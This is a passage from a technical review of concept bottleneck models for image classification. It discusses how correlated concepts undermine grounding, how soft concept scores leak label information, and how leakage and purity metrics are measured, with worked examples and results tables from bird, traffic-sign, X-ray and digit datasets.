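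The networks recognised the torus at every level of correlation. Accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, and it dropped earlier when the networks had less training data. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the number of images showing only one of the two shapes matters. If both concepts have frequency $p$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the share of such images is

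$$P(c_a \neq c_b) = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho).$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this is 5%, or 500 of 10,000 images. With a fifth of the data, the network has only 100 such images from which to learn the difference.

At a correlation of 1, no such images exist. Heidemann and colleagues trained networks on each of the 15 possible pairs at this level. Some of the results on uncorrelated test images were:

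| Pair that always occurs together | Accuracy for the first shape | Accuracy for the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% |
| Sphere and cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% |

In the first two rows, the network learned the more distinctive shape and apparently used it to predict both concepts. In the last row, it learned neither shape properly. Accuracy also fell for shapes outside the correlated pair. When the cube always appeared with the cone, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 80.7%. Using a separate network for each shape largely removed this side effect but did not generally fix predictions for the correlated pair.

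Giving more weight to images that show only one of the two shapes helped more. At a correlation of 0.88, multiplying the loss on these images by 12 raised the icosphere's accuracy from 93.4% to 97.0%. At 0.94, multiplying it by 14 raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6%. This method can't be used at a correlation of 1, because no images show only one of the shapes.

The threshold of 0.9 depended on the amount of data and on the shapes, so it is not a general safety limit. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes trained on a network's inner layers recovered concepts equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well above that.

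### Predicting a concept without seeing it

Raman and colleagues approach the problem mathematically. Their Theorem 6.1 concerns how accurately one could predict a concept $j$ from other concepts alone, assuming that one knows those perfectly. It uses rules of the form "if concept $i$ has value $r$, predict value $q$ for concept $j$". Suppose there are $s$ such rules, and each satisfies

$$P(c_j = q \mid c_i = r) \geq 1 - \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(c_i = r) \geq \beta.$$

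So each rule is wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, and it applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of the images. The theorem states that some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

$$\epsilon \leq \alpha + (1 - \beta)^s.$$

The proof constructs this predictor, which checks the rules in order, uses the first one that applies, and predicts "absent" if none does. The first term covers images where the rule is wrong, and the second covers images where no rule applies.

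With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $s = 10$, the bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.05 + 0.028 = 0.078$. Ten facts about the rest of a bird would then be enough to predict its tail colour with an error below 8%, even if the tail were outside the picture.

But the proof gets $0.7^{10}$ by multiplying the probabilities that each rule fails to apply. This is valid only if those events are independent, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. The proof also assumes that a rule is just as reliable on images where all the earlier rules failed to apply.

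Without these assumptions, the error can far exceed the bound. For example, suppose ten known concepts always occur together, in 30% of the images, and the target concept is present in 95% of those images and half of the others. All the stated conditions hold, but no rule applies to the remaining 70% of the images, where any guess is wrong half of the time. The error is $0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.365$, nearly five times the bound.

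The bound holds under the assumptions, but in this example it shows little about correlation. Suppose one rule predicted "present" and another "absent". Under independence, the second would apply to at least 30% of the images where the first applies, and one of the two would be wrong each time. That is too often for both to be 95% reliable, so all ten rules must predict the same value. The target concept must then have that value in at least 92% of the images, and always predicting that value would satisfy the same bound without any knowledge of the other concepts.

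A simpler version of the argument avoids these problems. One rule predicts that a concept is present whenever a second concept is present, and another predicts that it is absent whenever the second is absent. Exactly one rule applies to each image, so if each is wrong on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the images it applies to, the total error is at most $\alpha$. For the 2 and 4 of hearts, $\alpha$ is 0. This still supports the theorem's main point that strong correlations make it possible to predict a concept accurately without its own evidence. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such a predictor.

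### Copying familiar combinations

*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that it does. The study used FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with five parts, each of which comes in several variants. There are 2,592 possible combinations of variants, and 50 of them serve as classes. The models trained on 40 classes and then had to identify the parts of birds from the other ten. The training birds included every variant, but not in those combinations.

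On familiar classes, a jointly trained CBM identified the variant of each part correctly 94% to 99% of the time. On new classes, it was correct for 81% of wings, 77% of eyes, 72% of beaks and only 26% of tails. In 75% of its errors, it named the variant that had most often accompanied one of the bird's other parts in training. Ngo and colleagues calculate that 60% of errors would fit this description by chance, since some variants are common anyway. The bird results alone are therefore modest evidence of copying.

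Their results on photographs of real traffic signs are much clearer. In 84% of the cases where the joint CBM predicted the wrong pictogram on an unfamiliar sign, the predicted pictogram had appeared with the same frame in training. Based on the pictograms' frequencies alone, the expected figure would be 18%.

Changing how a model predicts labels from concepts does not remove this problem. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested several models on images of digits in which all the odd digits were green during training and all the even ones were green at test time. Every model's concept predictor learned the artificial link between color and parity, even in the model whose label predictor followed the true causal structure. The causal structure did help after an intervention that supplied the correct digit. That model then distinguished odd from even numbers with about 90%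 accuracy, and it gained more from the correction than any other model did.

The misleading feature can be something outside the named concepts. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A detector trained only on concept labels may use the background as evidence for wings. A correlation table of the labels would not reveal this, because "blue background" isn't one of the labels.

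### Training on more combinations

If fixed combinations of concepts cause the problem, more varied ones should reduce it. Raman and colleagues tested this on their synthetic scenes with eight shapes, the bird photographs and the everyday scenes in COCO. They kept between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in each training set and removed images with any other combination. They then measured locality intervention, which compares the scores of images that share a true value for a concept.

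Scores became more consistent as the number of combinations grew. With half the combinations, the measure fell to 0.06 on the synthetic scenes and 0.14 on the birds and everyday objects.

However, removing combinations also removes images, so the benefit of more combinations could come partly from having more data. In the bird dataset, where all images of a species share the same labels, removing a combination removes at least one whole species. Locality intervention can also miss shortcuts, so a lower value on this metric is only indirect evidence of better grounding.

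*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) helps to separate the effect of variety in training data from that of quantity. It tested image models on combinations of familiar concepts. Accuracy was nearly perfect on combinations seen in training but far lower on unseen ones. Training on more combinations narrowed this gap. Training on up to four times as many images of the same combinations also narrowed it, but a large gap remained. Heidemann and colleagues' results fit this pattern if the extra images include some that show only one of two correlated concepts.

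### What a dataset designer can control

An expert can start by using the label table to count, for each pair of concepts, how many images show only one of them. Heidemann and colleagues defined 43 concepts for German traffic signs, which form 903 pairs. Only 18 of these pairs had enough variety in the test images to measure accuracy separately on images where the two concepts agree and images where they differ.

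If images that show one concept without the other are rare, the designer can collect more of them or increase their weight in training. If the two concepts always occur together, relabelling cannot teach the network which pixels belong to which concept. Merging the concepts or dropping one would then be more honest than presenting two separate scores.

Furby and colleagues also recommend labelling each example separately and marking a concept as present only when it is visible. This would change many of the bird labels. Bader and colleagues examined 17 attributes, each in photographs of species that have it according to the class-level labels. The original annotations of the individual photographs matched the class-level labels in only 57.5% of cases, although some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes.

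Better labels would not remove every correlation between concepts, though. Heidemann and colleagues found that some of the strongest correlations in the bird data are between a blue forehead and a blue crown, and between yellow underparts and a yellow belly. The first reflects how birds look, and the second follows largely from the meaning of the words, since the belly is part of the underparts.

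Other correlations come from how people collected the images, and these are easier to fix. In a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties appear almost only in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites an experiment in which the directions that represented these two concepts inside a network were nearly the same. Photographs of clean-shaven men in neckties and of bearded men without them would help separate the concepts, and both are easy to find, unlike photographs of a blue jay with a yellow crown, which nobody can take.

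Artificial images can supply combinations that don't occur in nature, but so far they have helped only partly. Ngo and colleagues pasted parts from other classes into their training images of birds. Among images where the joint CBM's predicted parts matched exactly one class, they then measured how often that class was wrong. On unseen classes this share fell from 93% to 71%, while randomly erasing parts left it at 93%. Raman and colleagues showed with synthetic scenes that even complete independence between concepts does not guarantee grounding.

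## How information leaks through concept scores and how it is measured

Leakage is information in the concept scores about the label or other concepts beyond what the true concept values contain. It can occur even when a concept predictor depends on exactly the right pixels. Suppose the concept labels for "bone spur" record only whether a spur is present, but a network gives large spurs a score of 0.95 and small ones 0.7. The label predictor then receives information about the spur's size as well as its presence.

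Leakage makes a model harder to interpret, because the weight on "bone spur" reflects the spur's size as well as its presence. It also spoils corrections, because when a radiologist confirms a small spur by replacing 0.7 with 1, the label predictor treats the spur as very large.

### Information in bits

Researchers usually define leakage with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about the label $y$ before anything else is known:

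$$H(y) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

With four equally likely classes, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right class. The conditional entropy $H(y \mid c)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the concept $c$ is known, and the mutual information is the difference:

$$I(y; c) = H(y) - H(y \mid c).$$

It is zero when the concept gives no information about the label. In an invented example, four bird species are equally common and two have black wings.

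| Species | True "black wing" | Soft score | Score cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Information about the species | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The true value narrows four species down to two, so it carries 1 bit. The soft score has a different value for each species, so it carries the full 2 bits, one more than the concept. Cutting the score at 0.5 removes the extra bit. Concept accuracy is 100% before and after the cut, so it can't reveal this leakage.

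Information can also leak between concepts. Suppose species A and C have curved beaks. The true values of "black wing" and "curved beak" are then independent, so they share 0 bits of information. But the soft score for "black wing" identifies the species and therefore the beak shape. If someone corrects the score for "curved beak", the score for "black wing" still contains the old information about the beak.

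### A bottleneck with one concept

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by training models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck at a time. For comparison, they gave a label predictor the true value of the same concept. The table shows the error (RMSE) of the predicted arthritis grade.

| Model | Best single concept | Worst single concept | Average of the ten | All ten concepts together |
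|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With only one concept, the joint models had much lower errors than the concept's true value allows. Some did about as well as the network Koh and colleagues trained without a bottleneck, which had an error of 0.441. The choice of concept hardly mattered. The joint model's lowest error, 0.44, came from a concept whose true value gave the highest error, 0.80.

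This is possible because a knee concept has only a few levels, but its score can be any real number. In a jointly trained network, the score can stay close enough to the correct level to keep the concept loss low, while small shifts around that level encode the grade.

The one-concept design probably exaggerates the problem, because Margeloiu and colleagues kept the weight $\lambda$ that Koh and colleagues had used, so the task loss competed with one concept term instead of ten. The experiment shows that joint training can turn a concept score into a general-purpose channel for information, but it doesn't measure how much a full ten-concept model leaks.

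Independent and sequential models stayed close to what the true concept allows, but the sequential models did slightly better than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts and matched it for the tenth. The differences were at most 0.09 but larger than the variation between training runs, which suggests that a little information leaks even without joint training.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients to measure how much the label predictors relied on each concept to identify birds, and compared the results with those for a label predictor that used true concepts. The agreement, measured by $R^2$ (where 1 is a perfect match), was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. They interpret the imperfect agreement as a sign that the scores carry label information. This is weaker evidence than the knee experiment, because many of the 112 bird concepts overlap,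 and label predictors can weight overlapping concepts differently without leakage.

### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft scores can leak information even when the concept predictor has never received the task label. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and left out every 4 and 5. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the task was to tell odd digits from even.

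Both concepts are absent from every image, so their true values allow only chance accuracy (50%). Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept predictor first, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on its two output probabilities. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy.

The extra information comes from the classifier's probabilities, which depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent" and so vary even among images that get the same answer. In this experiment, the scores for "four" and "five" were correlated (−0.72 and −0.67) with position along the direction in which the digit images varied most. That position alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

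Concepts can leak information even when they have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues defined random concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of images, and the soft scores for these concepts also captured much of how the images were distributed. Leakage increased with the number of random concepts. A useful concept score is therefore not evidence that the concept itself matters. For example, a predicted probability of "increased tremors" may help to diagnose Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease are only weakly related in the data.

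Hard scores reduce this problem but don't always eliminate it. A single random hard concept shows only which side of a boundary an image is on, but many of them together can locate the image quite precisely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random hard concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

A hard score can also leak information through its mistakes. Suppose the thresholded score in the four-species example wrongly marks the wings of every bird of species C as black. The score then separates C from D, the two species without black wings. Someone who knows the true wing colour would gain an average of half a bit of information about the species by also seeing the score.

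### Two causes

Havasi and colleagues attribute leakage to incomplete concept sets and to concept predictors that are not expressive enough. A concept set is complete if the image provides no further information about the label once the true concepts are known. When the set is incomplete, encoding the missing information in the concept scores lowers the task loss.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with artificial data based on three independent random numbers. Each concept records whether one of the numbers is positive, and the label records whether at least two are. They trained a joint model with only two of the three concepts.

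If both true values are positive, the label is 1, and if both are negative, it is 0. In the other half of cases, the label depends entirely on the missing number. The best possible AUC from the two true values is therefore 0.875, which a network trained on them achieved. The joint model reached 0.999.

Information about the missing concept leaked into the scores for the other two, and each score predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Adding an unlabelled score to the model did not reliably reduce this leakage. Some leakage remained even when the model included all three concepts. Each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6, although the concepts were independent.

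The second cause is that most concept predictors estimate each concept separately and so miss how concepts occur together. If a blurry photograph shows a bird that is either black all over or not black at all, such a predictor gives "black wing" and "black crown" a probability of 0.5 each. A hard model that combines these probabilities as if the concepts were independent assigns a 25% chance to a black wing with a crown of another colour, which is impossible for this bird.

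A soft label predictor can avoid this mistake by learning that the pair (0.5, 0.5) stands for a bird of one colour. This improves its predictions but gives the two scores a joint meaning that neither concept's name describes. Havasi and colleagues' hard model can represent such combinations directly because it predicts the concepts one after another, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones.

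### Information that goes around the scores

Leakage passes through the concept scores. In some models, information also reaches the label predictor by another route, called a bypass or side channel, such as the residual connection that Raman and colleagues tested.

The energy-based CBM (ECBM), a less obvious case, learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together. According to *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), it predicts the label from an encoding of the image and uses the concepts only when someone intervenes. Its concept scores could therefore be free of leakage and still have little to do with the label it predicts before any intervention.

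A measure computed only from the concept scores can't detect information that bypasses them. Comparing the model's task accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts can reveal extra information, whether it reaches the prediction through the scores or around them.

### Leakage without poor grounding, and the reverse

The bone-spur score in the opening example leaks, but it is well grounded because it depends only on the pixels of the spur. Conversely, a hard detector of black wings could use only the bird's head and always be right. Its output would equal the true concept value in every image, so it couldn't carry additional information. It would still be poorly grounded and might fail on a bird with an unusual combination of head and wings.

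Alshami and colleagues found something close to this second case in CBM-Bench. Their three hard models showed almost no leakage, but on PartImageNet, Grad-CAM placed at most 16% of these models' positive attribution on the annotated parts.

A concept score that depends on features outside the concept's region can contribute to leakage. For example, a soft score for "black wing" that depends on the whole bird can reveal the species in more ways than one that depends only on the wing.

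### Measures based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues introduced two leakage scores in 2025. *Measuring What Matters* uses both, and CBM-Bench uses only the first, concept-task leakage (CTL). CTL compares how much a predicted concept and its true value reveal about the label. As Alshami and colleagues define it, the value for concept $j$ is

$$\text{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_j; y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c_j; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

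and the model's score is the average over all concepts. In the four-species example, the soft score carries 2 of the 2 bits and the true concept carries 1, so

$$\text{CTL} = \frac{2}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = 0.5.$$

After thresholding, it is 0. The second score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than their true values do, averaged over pairs of concepts.

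CTL compares the amount of information, not its content. If the score for "black wing" instead encoded whether the beak is curved, it would still carry 1 bit about the species, the same as the true wing colour, so CTL would be 0. Measuring concept accuracy would reveal a complete swap, but a partial one is harder to notice.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by asking what all the scores $\hat{c}$ add for someone who already knows all the true concepts $c$:

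$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

With "black wing" as the only concept, this gives 1 bit for the soft score in the example and 1 bit for the score that encodes the beak, whose leakage CTL does not detect.

If the concept set also includes "curved beak", however, the two true concepts together identify the species, so the scores can't add anything and the conditional measure is 0. CTL for the "black wing" score is still 0.5, because CTL tests whether each score contains information beyond its own concept, while the conditional measure tests whether the scores contain anything that the full concept set lacks. The conditional measure is always zero when every class has its own combination of class-level concepts.

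To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the concept scores. The estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses. They tested this method on synthetic data in which they could control how many input features influenced the scores without influencing the true concepts. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as they reduced the leakage. The estimates were most reliable with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

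Some estimates were negative, although true mutual information cannot be. An imperfect classifier overestimates the remaining uncertainty, and if the classifier with more inputs is the worse of the two, the difference falls below zero. A small positive estimate may therefore also be an error, especially with few examples.

### Measures of purity

Purity measures show whether each concept score represents only one concept. The Oracle Impurity Score uses AUCs instead of bits. For each pair of concepts, it compares the AUC for predicting one concept from the other's score with the AUC for predicting it from the other's true value. The metric is twice the root mean square of these differences. It is 0 if the concept scores are exactly as informative as the true values, and close to 1 if the concepts are independent but every concept score reveals all of them.

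Furby and colleagues found values between 0.19 and 0.26 for their playing-card models. These correspond to a typical AUC difference of about 0.10 to 0.13, so the concept scores revealed somewhat more about other cards than the true values did.

Alshami and colleagues define purity through the variation of information, a distance between a true concept $c_i$ and a predicted concept $\hat{c}_j$:

$$\text{VI}(c_i, \hat{c}_j) = H(c_i \mid \hat{c}_j) + H(\hat{c}_j \mid c_i), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{VI}(c_i, \hat{c}_j)}.$$

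The agreement $A_{ij}$ is 1 when the two match perfectly. The metric is the gap between the highest and second-highest agreement for each true concept, averaged over all concepts.

In the four-species example with two concepts, each correct hard score has an agreement of 1 with its own concept and 1/3 with the other, so purity is 0.67. If both soft scores identify the species, each has an agreement of 0.5 with both concepts, so purity is 0.

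Even perfect predictions don't reach a purity of 1, and the maximum depends on the data. For independent concepts that are each present in a tenth of the images, the maximum is about 0.48. Correlation between concepts lowers it further. Purity can therefore rank models on one dataset, but a difference in purity between datasets may not reflect any difference between the models.

### Training on shuffled concepts

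*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) tests for leakage without estimating mutual information. It shuffles the concept labels across the training images, so each image gets another image's concepts, and retrains the model with the correct task labels. The shuffled labels no longer describe the images, so a model that depends on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance.

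One dataset was CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs from 100 classes, so chance accuracy is 1%. Park used 892 concepts with labels from CLIP.

| Model | Accuracy with correct concepts | Accuracy with shuffled concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| SCBM | 64.3% | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 64.8% | 65.3% |

The label-free CBM lost no accuracy when its concepts became meaningless. It trains the concept layer before the label predictor, so joint training can't be the reason. Its label predictor uses continuous scores rescaled to a standard range, and the rescaling can magnify tiny differences between images. With 892 such scores, much of the image network's information can reach the label predictor, similar to what happened with Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts.

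The test was somewhat unfair to this model, because Park had to switch off a filter that would have removed every shuffled concept. But a second test supported the same conclusion. When Park replaced all the predicted concepts of normally trained models with their correct values, accuracy rose to 75.1% for both the hard CBM and the SCBM, but fell sharply for the label-free CBM.

Passing the shuffled-label test is weaker evidence than failing it. A network trained on random concept labels learns to give every image roughly the same probabilities, so its hard scores barely vary. Scores for meaningful concepts vary much more and can therefore leak more information.

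### Leakage in CBM-Bench

Alshami and colleagues measured almost no CTL in hard models and more in soft models on all three of their datasets. Hard models also had higher purity. Task accuracy shows how much the leaked information can help. In the table, AR-CBM and the two SCBMs are the hard models.

| Dataset | AR-CBM | SCBM-A | SCBM-G | Plain CBM | CEM | MCBM | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
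| CUB | 72% | 73% | 73% | 70% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9% | 10% | 10% | 71% | 75% | 72% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 58% | 70% | 52% | 80% | 81% | 83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has far fewer concepts than classes, so even a label predictor given the true concept values gets only about 12% right, and the hard models come close to that. The plain CBM reaches 71%, so most of its accuracy must come from information that the true concepts don't contain. On the bird dataset, where the concept set is much more informative, hard and soft models are about equally accurate.

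Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits how much soft models can leak. The PartImageNet results make this doubtful, because the plain CBM predicts 99% of those concepts correctly. The exact scores can still vary when the predictions are correct, as in the four-species example.

The near-zero CTL of hard models is also less informative than it looks. A binary score can carry at most 1 bit, while identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits, so the CTL of a hard bird concept can't exceed 0.13. The limit is usually much lower, because a class-level concept already carries as much information about the species as any binary value with the same frequency can. A hard score could carry more only by splitting the images more evenly than the true concept does.

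Another test in CBM-Bench removes concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the model's accuracy throughout. On the bird data, accuracy averaged 47% across the removals for the CEM and between 7% and 11% for the other five models. The CEM's vectors seem to contain much overlapping information about the species, so the remaining concepts can make up for the missing ones.

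### Leakage that is present and leakage that matters

Skirzyński and colleagues generated images of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts according to a known rule. One relevant feature is whether the feet are pointy or flat. There are ten kinds of feet, but the training images and the concept set include only six, so the concepts are incomplete for robots with the other four.

The table shows their leakage scores and the results of a test of whether the models rely on leaked information. In this test, they intervened by replacing concept scores with the model's own answers, "present" or "absent", which removes any extra information in the scores without changing the answers. For comparison, they also intervened with the true concept values. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for intervention.

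| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The ECBM has the lowest leakage scores because it predicts the label from the image, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information. Its accuracy still drops when it has to use its own concept predictions. A low leakage score therefore means little unless the predicted label depends on the concepts.

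By contrast, the plain CBM's scores contain some extra information about the label, but replacing them with hard answers made no difference, so its label predictor was not using that information. The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between models are uncertain.

A further experiment shows more clearly that the CEM's concept vectors can contain information that a label predictor trained on familiar robots can't use reliably. Robots with any of the four unfamiliar kinds of feet have none of the six foot concepts, so the concepts' true values can't distinguish pointy feet from flat ones. Yet a probe trained on the CEM's foot vectors for these robots made that distinction with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

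The test with the model's own answers also exposed leakage in a label-free CBM with concepts labelled by CLIP. Its accuracy on the selected robots fell by 11.3 points when interventions used its own answers and by 14.7 points when they used the true values. Part of this drop may have a different cause, because each intervention sets a score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, and several such extreme values together may be unlike anything in training.

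Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar contrast on Derm7pt, a collection of skin images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians. A CBM trained on the clinicians' labels improved from 69.0% to 83.8% when all its concepts were corrected. A label-free CBM started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and returned to 68.8% after all seven.

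## Where accuracy on bird images comes from

CBMs and CEMs often identify more than 70% of the birds in CUB correctly. Saralajew and colleagues investigated where this accuracy comes from, testing for leakage and poor grounding. They trained models on the standard 112 concepts, using either the usual class-level labels or the crowdworkers' original instance-level annotations of each photograph.

### What the labels can support

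The two sets of labels agree on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, close to the 82.5% that Bader and colleagues had found. The crowdworkers also recorded how certain they were of each answer. Keeping only the most certain answers discards nearly half of the pairs but raises agreement to just 84%, so the workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement.

Hidden body parts are one cause of disagreement between workers and class-level labels. For their sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues kept only photographs that clearly showed every relevant body region, because participants could not have checked concepts about hidden regions. But in almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. This can happen when a bird's sex or plumage differs from that in most photographs of its species.

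A model that reproduced the workers' answers perfectly would therefore score only 82% against the class-level labels. The CBM and CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels scored about 95%. They conclude that accuracy this high requires predicting a species' typical concepts even where the photograph doesn't show them. Their conclusion is probably somewhat too strong, because the workers also made mistakes, and a careful expert might agree with the class-level labels more often.

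To measure how much the annotations reveal about the species, they then trained classifiers on the true instance-level concepts, without images. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds. Class-level concepts would be useless for this test because each species has its own combination, so a lookup table would always be right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the CUB concept set complete and Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete because the class-level values determine the species but the instance-level values do not.

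A model can legitimately exceed 37.5%, because a network can see the shade of red in a wing, which a binary label for "red wing" doesn't record. Noise in the annotations also lowers the figure. The training set also has only about 24 photographs per species. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a rough range, and much higher accuracy as a reason to look for other sources of information.

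### Rebuilding the species from the scores

A CEM shows its user one score per concept, but its label predictor receives vectors, which can contain much more information. To test whether the scores account for the predictions, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a linear probe that predicts the species from the concept scores alone. They subtracted the probe's accuracy from the model's and called the difference the bypass gap. They also fitted probes to the thresholded scores and to the CEM's vectors.

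| | CBM, class-level labels | CEM, class-level labels | CBM, instance-level labels | CEM, instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own species accuracy | 72.6% | 76.9% | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| Probe on soft scores | 69.0% | 69.7% | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| Probe on hard scores | 68.5% | 69.5% | 52.1% | 38.8% |
| Probe on vectors | – | 75.0% | – | 68.6% |
| Bypass gap (percentage points) | 3.6 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 15.3 |

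The CEM's scores don't fully account for its predictions, especially with instance-level labels. A linear probe on its vectors recovers nearly all of its accuracy, so the vectors contain the missing information.

The CBM's smaller gap is harder to interpret. Its label predictor should receive only the concept scores, so information has no obvious way to bypass them. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network while the probe was fitted afterwards, which may explain the gap.

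With class-level labels, thresholding the scores barely reduces accuracy, because the labels themselves identify the species and thresholded scores can too. Saralajew and colleagues compared the CEM's thresholded scores with each species' list of class-level concepts. On average, the closest list differed from the scores in only about 4 of the 112 concepts, and choosing the species with the closest list was right 70.5% of the time. This is not leakage when measured against class-level labels, but a network can produce such a list just by recognising the species.

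In the instance-level results, the CBM's hard scores support 52.1% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for the true annotations. Its predicted concepts therefore reveal more about the species than the kind of labels it learned from. Leakage through systematic mistakes could cause this, but there is also a harmless explanation. A network trained on noisy labels tends to learn the usual answer for birds that look alike, which averages out individual workers' errors. The CBMs and CEMs trained on instance-level labels matched the class-level labels 84% of the time and instance-level labels 80% of the time. That fits the harmless explanation, although a network that recognised the species and gave its typical concepts would produce the same pattern.

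### Four design choices

Species information can also enter the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that allow this and describe a stricter alternative to each.

One factor is the size of the receptive field. In an ordinary ResNet-50 it covers most or all of the image, so a score for "black wing" can depend on the head or the background. The stricter option is BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019). BagNet replaces many of the 3×3 convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, with 1×1 convolutions, which do not, so each final feature depends on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

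Designers also choose whether all concepts share one set of features or each concept gets its own projection of the backbone's output. Sharing encourages the network to learn features useful for many concepts at once, so the scores of related concepts may rise together.

The size of the feature vector can matter as well. An ordinary concept score is the product of a weight vector $w_i$ and a feature vector $z$, which one can write as

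$$s_i = w_i^\top z = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. Doubling the length of $z$ doubles every score, even though $z$ points in the same direction. Two concepts with scores of 1 and 2, or probabilities of 73% and 88%, would rise to 88% and 98%. The stricter option uses only the cosine.

Saralajew and colleagues tested this on a standard CBM. Longer feature vectors correlated with more concepts at extreme scores (0.575). When they fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They infer that length carries information about the species. Their other results make this doubtful, because a ResNet-50 with shared features and cosine scores later reached a probe accuracy of 65%. The drop may have more to do with how that CBM's label predictor handled scores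 confined between −1 and 1.

The remaining choice is whether to train the concept predictor on concept labels alone or also on the task loss, as in joint training.

### Removing the sources one at a time

To compare these choices, Saralajew and colleagues built models from a common template. At each location $(u,v)$ of the feature map, the model computes a vector $z_i(u,v)$ for concept $i$ and compares it with a learned concept vector $p_i$. The concept score is the highest cosine similarity anywhere in the image:

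$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v} \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\, p_i\big).$$

A linear probe on the frozen scores then predicts the species. Since the probe has no other input, its accuracy measures how much information about the species the scores contain. All the models below learned from class-level labels.

| Backbone | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
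| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

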